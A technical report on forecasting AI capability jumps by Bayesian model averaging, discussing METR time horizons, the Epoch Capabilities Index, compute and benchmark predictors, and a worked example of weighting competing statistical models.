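# Forecasting jumps in AI capability by averaging over competing statistical models

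## What is being forecast, and why one statistical model is not enough

People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence usually start with a record of when past systems came out, how much computing went into training them, and how they scored on standard tests, called benchmarks. They fit an equation to that record and extend it forward. However, several quite different equations can fit the record about equally well and still give different forecasts beyond the last data point. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) is a long-established method for dealing with this problem. The forecaster keeps several equations, assigns each a probability based on the data, and averages their forecasts, weighted by those probabilities. Economists, weather forecasters and epidemiologists already use this method, but most AI forecasters do not.

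AI researchers use the word "model" for a trained AI such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, and statisticians use it for an equation. This report calls the trained AI an *AI system* and an equation that forecasts its capability a *candidate model*. A *predictor* is any measured quantity that a candidate model uses to make its forecast, such as release date or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). The predictors in a candidate model are its *predictor set*. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), for instance, compares six candidate models whose predictor sets draw on training compute, release date, a chatbot rating based on users' votes, and a summary of several benchmark scores.

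### Two ways of putting a number on capability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, expresses capability as a length of working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script; one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals worked through most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts that came to 2,529 hours. AI systems then attempted the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each system the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its successes and failures:

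P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the length of task that the system completes half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading system of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Across 13 systems released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. Horizons for 80% reliability are about five times shorter.

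METR's time horizon estimates depend on which tasks are included and how the statistical model is fitted. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and its estimate of the pace of progress went up, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. For another correction, METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. The data are weakest for the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR, commenting on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest had a measured human time. According to a summary by Globaia, the highest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and METR flags anything above 16 hours as less reliable.

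The other common measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and answers a different problem. Benchmarks wear out. A hard one gives every system close to zero for a while, then scores climb, and within months or a few years the leading systems all sit near 100% and the test no longer separates them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many benchmarks into one scale with a single equation:

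score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the capability of the AI system, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is the slope, which reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A system scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated all the Cs, Ds and αs together, by least squares, from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks by 179 systems. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if you add the same amount to every C and D, or double every C and D while halving every α. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by setting D = 0 and α = 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading.

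On that scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The formula gives them expected WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, so the two systems look close. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 2.1 and the same slope, their expected scores would be 38% and 63%. The published ECI rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The fit uses neither release date nor training compute, so a candidate statistical model can use both to predict the ECI without circularity.

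A single capability score misses differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better on a coding benchmark than its C implies, while several Claude systems do worse than expected on a benchmark that uses images. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions fix the size of an ECI point, so ten points at one end of the scale need not be the same gain as ten points at the other. The ECI and the time horizon do move together closely (Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 between capability and the logarithm of the horizon, where 1 would be a perfect fit). This agreement is only partly reassuring, because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark automatically.

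### Three events that go by the name of a jump

A *capability jump* can mean that one AI system performs far above the prior trend, that the pace of progress rises and stays higher, or that the best system crosses a stated level. These need not happen together, so a forecast can't be scored unless it specifies which one it means.

OpenAI's o1, released on 17 December 2024, scored far above trend. It was one of the first reasoning systems, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI puts it at 142.7 on the ECI. Epoch's straight line through the leading non-reasoning systems is at about 134.3 on that date, and the upper end of its 90% prediction interval is about 139.2. So o1 was more than 8 points above a line that rose about 6 points a year. Epoch's fit includes two systems released after o1, but the gap would be larger without them. Both lie above the line, and a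 plain least-squares refit of Epoch's figures that leaves them out is about a point lower in December 2024, though the interval would be wider with fewer points.

The choice of line matters far more. Epoch also fits a line to the reasoning systems alone, which gives a value of about 141 on the day of o1's release, and o1 is unremarkable compared with that line. Whether an AI system is far above trend therefore depends on the candidate model used, so two forecasters with the same data can disagree about whether a jump took place.

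The usual example of a lasting increase in the pace of AI progress is 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April of that year.

A score can cross a set level without being a surprise. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on 23 April 2026, was the first system with an estimated ECI above 160, at 161.7, and the trend line through the reasoning systems reached 160 in the same week. The 90% interval around GPT-5.5 Pro's score starts at 159, so its true score may be below 160. That level is only a round number, but planners have reasons to name levels in advance. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy institute RAND, suggests that governments should revisit their assumptions if AI systems can complete software projects of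 several weeks on their own.

### Two kinds of not knowing

Suppose a capability score is near 100 in year 0 and near 140 in year 4. One candidate model is the straight line 100 + 10t, with t in years. Another is the curve 101 + 8t + 0.5t². Over those four years the two models never differ by more than one point, which is less than the measurement error on most real scores. But in year 8 the line gives 180 and the curve gives 197.

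Suppose the data determine the line's slope only to within half a point a year. The forecast for year 8 should then be a range, about 177 to 183. That range reflects *parameter uncertainty*, which is not knowing the exact values of a given model's parameters. It leaves out *model uncertainty*, which is not knowing which candidate model is right. The curve's range would be wider, because four years of data barely constrain its bend. But accounting for uncertainty in the line's slope still leaves 197 well outside the line's range.

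*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains why pairs like this are common in growth processes. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA. Growth that eventually levels off at a ceiling K follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K. While A is at 1% of the ceiling, the extra term slows growth by only 1%, which is too little to detect in noisy measurements. The same paper notes that a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a finite date, can also fit well for a long time before an upper bound noticeably slows growth. An excellent fit to early data is therefore weak evidence about the late part of the curve.

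In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a straight line and a quadratic fit the time-horizon results about equally well, but they forecast different dates for a horizon of 125 years. The average date is July 2032 for the straight line and December 2029 for the quadratic.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) explains that Bayesian model averaging (BMA) deals with uncertainty about both parameter values and models by averaging first over the possible parameter values within each candidate model, and then over the candidate models.

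### What goes missing when the best fit wins

Forecasters commonly try several candidate models, keep the one that fits best, and report its forecast with its own error bars. Those error bars are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty about whether the chosen model has the right form. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls this overconfidence and gives avoiding it as a main reason to average over models.

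The choice of the best model can also be nearly arbitrary. Many predictors of AI capability rise together. *Random Subset Averaging* (2025) explains that in such cases many candidate models perform about equally well on the available data, so a small change in the data can change which model ranks first, and the forecast changes too. A forecaster who picks the best model again each quarter might report a large revision when little has happened.

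For anyone who wants a warning, the worst effect of selecting a single model is that it can understate the chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model has a 60% probability of being right and puts the chance of a jump next year at 2%, while a second has the remaining 40% and puts that chance at 45%. Selecting the more probable model gives a forecast of 2%. Averaging the two by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 45%, or about 19%. Most planners would do nothing at 2% but might act at 19%, and the entire difference comes from including a model that selection discards despite its 40% chance of being right.

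Averaging helps only if at least one candidate model allows for what is coming. Ho and colleagues extended a straight line from the ECI record as it stood at the start of September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as close to a worst case because it fell just before the first reasoning systems. The line slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Averaging in more straight lines would not have fixed the forecast, but a model that allowed progress to speed up could have, if it had kept enough weight. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work, lists this dependence on the candidate models as a drawback of BMA, which implicitly assumes that the true model is among them.

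These forecasts should be judged by their calibration. A forecaster is calibrated when stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen. Judging calibration takes many forecasts, because one hit or miss shows very little. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher reports that forecasts made in January 2026 for the rest of the year already looked much too conservative a month later. That is a warning sign about those forecasts, but little evidence of the forecaster's calibration in general. Larger sets of resolved forecasts are scarce, which Sarma and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of the field.

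### How little has been tried

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) found little published work that even attempted rigorous statistical models of AI progress. There is more now, but it stops short of averaging over models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* ranked its six candidate models by how well they predicted, and the top two, both starting from release date, came out close together. Keeping only the winner in such a case discards a model that predicted nearly as well. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight growth curves on held-out data and reported which did best, without combining them. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* comes closest to averaging, since it works through a scenario in which two growth curves are each given a weight of one half by hand.

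Interest in using several models is growing in the neighbouring field of AI risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and recommended keeping several risk models and comparing their results, citing the use of Bayesian model averaging (BMA) in climate science and epidemiology as a precedent. They add that disagreement between models is itself useful because it shows which assumptions matter most. They leave open the question of how to combine the models' outputs.

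A few searches of arXiv and the wider web on 4 December 2026 returned no published study that runs full BMA over subsets of the predictors of AI capability, but they were too few to rule one out. For now, evidence on how well the full procedure works has to come from other fields, where records are longer and the thing being measured changes more slowly.

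## The predictors of AI capability and the sets they form

Before averaging over candidate models, a forecaster has to decide which predictors the models may use. Even a predictor that fits past data very well may itself need forecasting before it is useful. For an AI system due out in eighteen months, the forecaster can assume a release date and make a fair guess at the training compute, but has no benchmark scores.

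### Release date and training compute

Release date predicts what an AI system can do only because training runs have grown and training methods have improved year after year, so the date stands in for both. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which compares six candidate models. The date is also public even when a company discloses little else.

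Release date mainly helps predict the capability of the best systems of their time. Qwen2.5-72B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B came out within days of each other in September 2024, but they scored 56% and 17% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Release date also doesn't reflect changes in investment, so a candidate model based on date alone will forecast the usual gain even for a year in which nobody can afford a larger training run.

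Training compute is closer to a cause. More of it lets a developer train a larger network on more data, and capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues write this as

C = k log F + b

where C is capability on their scale (GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-5 at 2.65), F is training compute, and log is the natural logarithm. The return to compute is k, and b reflects the quality of the training methods. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama systems, because systems in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to C.

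Fitting the equation to every system with a compute estimate raises k to 0.22, or about 0.51 for each tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues expected this bias. Later systems have both more compute and better methods, so leaving the methods out of a candidate model inflates the estimated effect of compute. How much each contributes is very uncertain. The compute needed to reach a given capability falls about 6-fold a year using the family estimates of k, 2.7-fold using the pooled estimate, and 20-fold using a regression that includes both compute and release date.

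This matters little while compute keeps growing at its old pace, but it can decide the forecast if growth slows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the rule

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

and estimates the ratio from OpenAI's systems alone, because OpenAI has the most data on both quantities. If compute growth halves, a time horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. If compute stops growing, so does the horizon. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, by contrast, is that better methods would still add about 0.3 to C each year at constant training compute, more than half the recent pace of 0.55. Their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. Part of the disagreement may come from what each counts as compute. The slowdown forecast uses OpenAI's projected spending on compute, some of which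 may pay for the experiments that produce better methods, while Ho and colleagues count only the final training run.

The leading companies rarely publish their training compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines a sample of 62 AI systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems have none, including every closed system released in 2026. These gaps follow companies' disclosure policies, so a forecaster who treats them as random will let those policies affect the forecast. Even without gaps, the compute figures that Pimpale and colleagues use would cover only the initial training run. They leave out later training and the computing that reasoning systems do while they answer.

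### Scores on other benchmarks

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so it makes sense to condense many scores into one general factor. Principal component analysis, a common tool for this, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most across systems. This sum is called the first principal component, or PC-1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

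*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this to 77 systems from 21 families, using eight benchmarks. PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three components for about 97%. PC-1 is roughly an average of all the benchmark scores, while the second component gives more weight to mathematics and code and the third to programming. Within a family, PC-1 rose linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9). Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, but the same components worked for all of them. Researchers had usually studied scaling by training one family at several sizes, which few could afford, but now they could use public scores from many families instead.

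The method's best-known result concerns "emergent" abilities, which seem to be absent in smaller systems and then to appear abruptly at a certain scale. Ruan and colleagues took four tasks thought to show this pattern: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Using only weaker systems, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts accuracy from the first three components. For the two language tasks, they used 47 systems trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut that limit to a quarter and removed a mathematics benchmark from the inputs, since the forecast would otherwise have been too easy. The curve predicted the accuracy of the stronger systems they had held back much better than training compute did. Accuracy rose steeply but smoothly, which is easy to mistake for a jump when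 a study has only five systems spread over a wide range of sizes.

Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of multi-step agent tasks from systems that scored more than 10 points lower. That test was small because they held out only the top tenth of systems. Their test on new systems is more convincing. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 systems released in the meantime, including the largest Llama 3.1. The curves for the four "emergent" tasks still predicted well.

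The curve can forecast how well a stronger system will do on the harder task, but it can't give a date on its own because it needs that system's ordinary benchmark scores first. It also needs some systems that already perform slightly above chance on the task. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that extrapolation is a poor guide to tasks at which AI systems still fail.

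A general factor partly duplicates release date. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor (R² 0.505). Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%. So some of what looks like general ability is the tendency of newer systems to do better at everything, but most of the factor remains after the adjustment.

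The simplest alternative to a general factor is the score on one related benchmark, which should predict well if both tests require the same skills. Ho and colleagues compared the two approaches as predictors of the logarithm of METR's time horizon. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the systems with a measured horizon and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor of log time horizon | R² on held-out systems |
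|---|---|
| Combined capability score C | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 0.97 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | below 0 |

An R² below zero on held-out data means the predictions were worse than guessing the average horizon for every system. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because METR's tasks are mostly software. The line for the combined score, C, gives a horizon of exp(3.69C − 4.58) minutes. That is about three hours for GPT-5, and raising C by 0.1 lengthens the horizon by about 45%.

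FrontierMath's 0.97 is weak evidence that it predicts better than the combined score. Only about ten systems had both a FrontierMath score and a measured horizon, so the 60/40 split leaves roughly four to test on. Even if the true squared correlation were only 0.62, the median for single benchmarks, four randomly drawn systems would show 0.97 or more about one time in twelve, assuming normally distributed data. Held-out R² is a stricter measure, so the real chance is somewhat lower. With 18 benchmarks in the comparison, one such result could easily be luck. Six benchmarks in all beat the combined score, but none had more than 13 data points, about half as many as the combined score had. Another 20 benchmarks shared fewer than five systems with METR's data, too few to test.

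The relationship between two tests can also depend on the scale used for the scores. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In raw percentages, each extra point on MMLU went with 1.31 extra points on MMLU-Pro. After a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the slope was 0.98, so the scores on the two tests differed by a nearly constant amount. A forecaster who extrapolates from both fits will get different predictions.

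### Time horizon, coding uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses predictors that are closer to practical work. It forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI system so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In a 2026 update, the group bases its estimate on time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

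Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. In the group's simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

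Nobody knows the present value of this predictor. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound is 1.04, from a METR study that found uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks those figures are too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives about 44 months. The growth rate is just as uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's employee surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure is a median among heavy users of its coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. The forecasters also suspect that employees overestimate the benefit.

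Epoch AI looked for uplift in finished work instead. It had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to make each accepted code change by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex project. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

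Revenue is easier to count. People pay for AI that does useful work, and the AI Futures Project finds that the leading company's annualised revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much computing a company devotes to customers. The forecasters expect growth to slow, and they assume a current rate of five to seven times a year, although Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years.

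Time horizon is the easiest of the three signs to measure as a capability, but the forecasters are unsure what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. A single horizon also hides large differences between kinds of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly difficult software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. The measured rate of progress also depends on the test. Across seven systems measured on both versions of METR's task suite, Costa found that each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a series that joins old values to new ones could show faster progress when only the test had changed.

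All three methods gave the AI Futures Project similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as some reason for more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the parameters for all three and admit they may have leaned towards their existing views. The methods also share most of a larger model, differing in how they set the capability level at which the Automated Coder arrives. Each forecaster combines the results using their own judgement of how to weight them, and gives uplift the most weight.

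### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues tested four predictors against one another: release date, training compute, PC-1 and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems and vote for the better one. Three of their six routes start from date and three from compute. A direct route fits an S-shaped curve from the starting quantity x to the benchmark score y:

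y = σ(ax + b)

A two-step route first fits a straight line from x to an intermediate measure z, which is either PC-1 or Elo, and then an S-shaped curve from z to the score:

z = cx + d, then y = σ(ez + f)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is again an S-shaped curve in x. So the intermediate measure adds no new input to the forecast, but it lets the forecaster use more data. The forecaster fits the straight line only to frontier systems, meaning those that no system with an earlier date or less compute had beaten. The forecaster can fit the second equation to every system, assuming that frontier systems convert general capability into benchmark scores in the same way as the rest.

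For the backtest, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 systems by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted each route to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error for frontier systems, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives more weight to large ones. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

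| Route | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Through Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| Through PC-1 | 0.082 | 0.105 |

In a separate test on all systems, which used the actual value of each predictor, the error was 0.068 for PC-1, 0.080 for Elo, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for date. Although date was the worst predictor in this test, the two best routes for frontier systems start from it. This is probably because companies release small and large systems side by side, so the date predicts the capability of the best available system fairly well but that of a typical system poorly.

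The ranking of the six routes is uncertain. Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors are noisy because there are few frontier systems, and some test periods lasted only two months. There is no obvious reason why Elo helped when the route started from date but did much harm when it started from compute.

The paper used the route from date through Elo for its real forecasts. This route came second, but Elo ratings were available for nearly all leading systems, while the benchmark scores needed for PC-1 were not. The paper tested 17 systems in a simple agent program on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For RE-Bench, which covers machine-learning research and where 1.0 is the level of a human expert, it used METR's scores for eight systems. Because results depend heavily on the agent program, the paper made separate forecasts for simple programs and for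 the best public results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple program and 62% in the best public one.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple program | January 2026, best public results | Date of a strong score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
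| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

For the first two benchmarks, the dates in the last column refer to the best public results. With the simple program, the 90% mark moves to January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and to June 2027 on Cybench.

Pimpale and colleagues produced the intervals by bootstrapping, resampling their data 10,000 times and refitting each time. Every refit used the same route, so the intervals cover parameter uncertainty but not model uncertainty. Even so, the RE-Bench interval is nearly eight years wide. They also cautioned that most of the systems in their data predated reasoning systems, which could make the forecasts too low.

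SWE-bench Verified no longer offers a clean test of these forecasts. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems that AI systems often failed and released the results in February 2026. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems in training, so a score near 90% may partly reflect memorization. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its September 2026 page. The simple-program forecasts are also hard to score, because that would require running new systems in the same program, and public leaderboards mix results from many programs.

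### Sixteen sets from four predictors

A candidate model can include or omit each predictor, so K predictors form 2^K possible sets. The four predictors in Pimpale and colleagues' study form 16. One set is empty, four contain one predictor, six contain two, four contain three, and one contains all four. A model with no predictors forecasts the same average score for every system. Pimpale and colleagues tested each predictor separately, which leaves the eleven larger sets untried. Ten predictors would form 1,024 sets and twenty would form more than a million, and choosing between straight lines and curves would add more candidate models.

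Many of these sets produce models that fit the past record almost equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute has grown tenfold every two years while a capability score has risen 10 points a year. A model based on date alone attributes 10 points to each year, and one based on compute alone attributes 20 points to each tenfold increase. A third model uses both and attributes 5 points to each year and 10 to each tenfold increase. All three fit the record equally well. If compute growth then slows to tenfold every four years, they forecast annual gains of 10, 5 and 7.5 points respectively. We can't choose between them from the past record, because date and compute have always moved together.

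The predictors also overlap in real data, though less neatly. *One Capability or Many?* repeated its adjustment on 58 systems with known compute. Adjusting for date alone reduced the leading factor's share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute reduced it by only 9.3. The paper suggests that later systems are also larger, so the two predictors divide the same variation. That would explain why adding compute didn't increase the reduction, but not why the reduction shrank. PC-1 and Elo also overlap, with an R² of 0.74 in Pimpale and colleagues' data.

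Treating each pair as exact duplicates, which overstates the overlap, sorts the 16 sets into four distinct models:

| | Neither PC-1 nor Elo | PC-1, Elo or both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither date nor compute | 1 set | 3 sets |
| Date, compute or both | 3 sets | 9 sets |

A forecaster who gives all 16 sets the same prior probability therefore gives 9/16, or 56%, to one of four distinct models and about 6% to another, before looking at any data. Adding a fifth predictor that closely tracks release date would make this split more uneven. The prior probabilities have to account for this imbalance. Ho and colleagues describe a similar flaw in their own method, where splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its influence on the capability score.

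It is better to keep both predictors in each overlapping pair, because near-duplicates can give different forecasts when one of them stops predicting capability well. Missing data is a harder problem. A fair comparison of predictor sets requires fitting them to the same AI systems, and only seven systems in Costa's sample have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. A linear candidate model with four predictors and a constant would require estimating five coefficients from those seven systems. Leaving compute out raises the number of systems to as many as 26, but then none of the candidate models can be used to forecast the effect of a slowdown in compute.

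## Bayesian model averaging step by step

In this invented example, a forecaster has capability scores for 25 AI systems and uses Bayesian model averaging (BMA) to forecast the best score a year from now. Candidate model A treats the score as a straight-line function of release date. Model B adds a bend to that line so that progress can speed up or slow down, which requires one more coefficient. Model C treats the score as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute.

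### The four steps

The prior probability P(Mⱼ) is the probability that the forecaster gives model j before looking at the scores. Here each model gets one third.

The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that the model gives to the observed scores y, averaged over its possible parameter values θⱼ:

p(y | Mⱼ) = ∫ p(y | θⱼ, Mⱼ) p(θⱼ | Mⱼ) dθⱼ

The second factor in the integral is the prior on the parameters, which states how plausible each value was before the data came in.

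Bayes' rule then gives the posterior model weight:

P(Mⱼ | y) = p(y | Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ p(y | Mᵢ) P(Mᵢ)

Finally, the forecast for a future score y* is a mixture of the models' separate forecasts:

p(y* | y) = Σⱼ p(y* | y, Mⱼ) P(Mⱼ | y)

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* derives all of this from the ordinary rules of probability, treating the identity of the right model as one more unknown.

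The integral is often hard to compute, so many forecasters approximate it with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability of the data at the best-fitting parameter values. A lower BIC is better, and the weights become

weight of model j ∝ P(Mⱼ) × exp(−BICⱼ/2)

Only differences in BIC matter, so the table subtracts 40 from each value before taking the exponential.

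| Model | BIC | exp(−(BIC − 40)/2) | Posterior weight | Forecast (SD) | Chance of a score above 175 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40.0 | 1.000 | 0.610 | 165 (3) | 0.04% |
| B | 41.2 | 0.549 | 0.335 | 172 (5) | 27% |
| C | 44.8 | 0.091 | 0.055 | 160 (3) | almost 0 |
| Combined | | | 1 | 167.1 (5.3) | 9.2% |

The combined mean m is the weighted average of the three means mⱼ. The variance has two parts:

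variance = Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ² + Σⱼ wⱼ (mⱼ − m)²

where wⱼ is a model's weight and sⱼ its standard deviation. The first sum is the uncertainty within the models, 14.4 in this example. The second is the disagreement between them, 13.5. So nearly half of the total variance of 27.9 comes from not knowing which model is right. A alone has a variance of 9.

Almost all of the 9.2% comes from B, which contributes 0.335 × 27%. A normal curve with the mixture's mean and standard deviation would understate the risk, giving 6.7%, because its upper tail is thinner than the mixture's.

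The answer also depends on the prior probabilities. If the forecaster considers B twice as plausible as each of the others before seeing the data, B's weight rises to 0.50 and the chance of a score above 175 rises to 13.8%.

### Why an extra predictor has to earn its place

A model with an extra predictor always fits the existing data at least as well as the same model without it, so a better fit alone can't justify the addition. The marginal likelihood corrects for this by averaging the likelihood over all the parameter values the prior allows, including those that fit badly. Suppose the best bend makes the data eight times more probable than the straight line does, but only a tenth of the bends the prior allows fit that well and the rest fit hopelessly. The average is 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 times the straight line's likelihood, so the straight line is slightly favored.

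The marginal likelihood also equals the product of the probabilities a model assigns to each score, given only the earlier scores. A model with many loosely constrained coefficients predicts poorly until there is enough data to estimate them, and those poor early predictions lower the product.

The same rule updates the weights when a new result arrives. Suppose next year's best system scores 172. The probability density at that score was 0.0087 under A's forecast and 0.080 under B's. Multiplying each density by the model's old weight, then rescaling so the weights sum to 100%, raises B's weight from 33% to 83% and lowers A's to 17%.

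The penalty for a predictor depends on how wide a prior the forecaster puts on its coefficient. If the prior in the earlier example allowed twice the range of bends, the share that fit well would halve, and the average would fall from 0.8 to 0.4 on the same data. An extremely wide prior favours the simpler model whatever the data, which statisticians call the Bartlett or Lindley paradox. A forecaster who chooses a huge range to stay neutral therefore biases the comparison against the predictor. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, recommend a prior that is nearly flat over the values the data support and not much wider than that.

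A common choice for linear models is the g-prior. It centres the coefficients on zero and gives them g times the variance that their least-squares estimates would have. The marginal likelihood then has a simple form:

p(y | Mⱼ) ∝ (1 + g)^((n − 1 − kⱼ)/2) × [1 + g(1 − Rⱼ²)]^(−(n − 1)/2)

In this formula kⱼ counts only the predictors, and Rⱼ² is the share of the variation in the scores that the model explains. For a given R², each extra predictor divides the marginal likelihood by √(1 + g). With 24 AI systems and g = 24, the divisor is 5, and a predictor added to a model with an R² of 0.90 has to raise R² to about 0.92 to keep the marginal likelihood from falling. With g = 10,000, the divisor is 100 and the required R² is 0.93.

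Setting g equal to n gives the *unit information prior*, which carries about as much information as a single data point. In large samples it leads to the same weights as BIC. Hoeting and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this prior favours simple models too much, but reply that if BIC weights still favour an effect, the evidence for it is solid. That is a good defence when the question is whether an effect exists. For a warning system, the same caution is a drawback, because the simpler model is usually the one without an acceleration.

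The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, whereas BIC adds ln n, which is 3.2 for 25 systems. Under AIC, models A and B tie in the example, so B's weight rises to 0.48 and the chance of a score above 175 rises from 9.2% to 13.2%. Supporters of AIC weights argue that no true model exists and that BIC therefore gives too much weight to the best-scoring model. Forecasters should report the result under both criteria, since the data don't determine which penalty is right.

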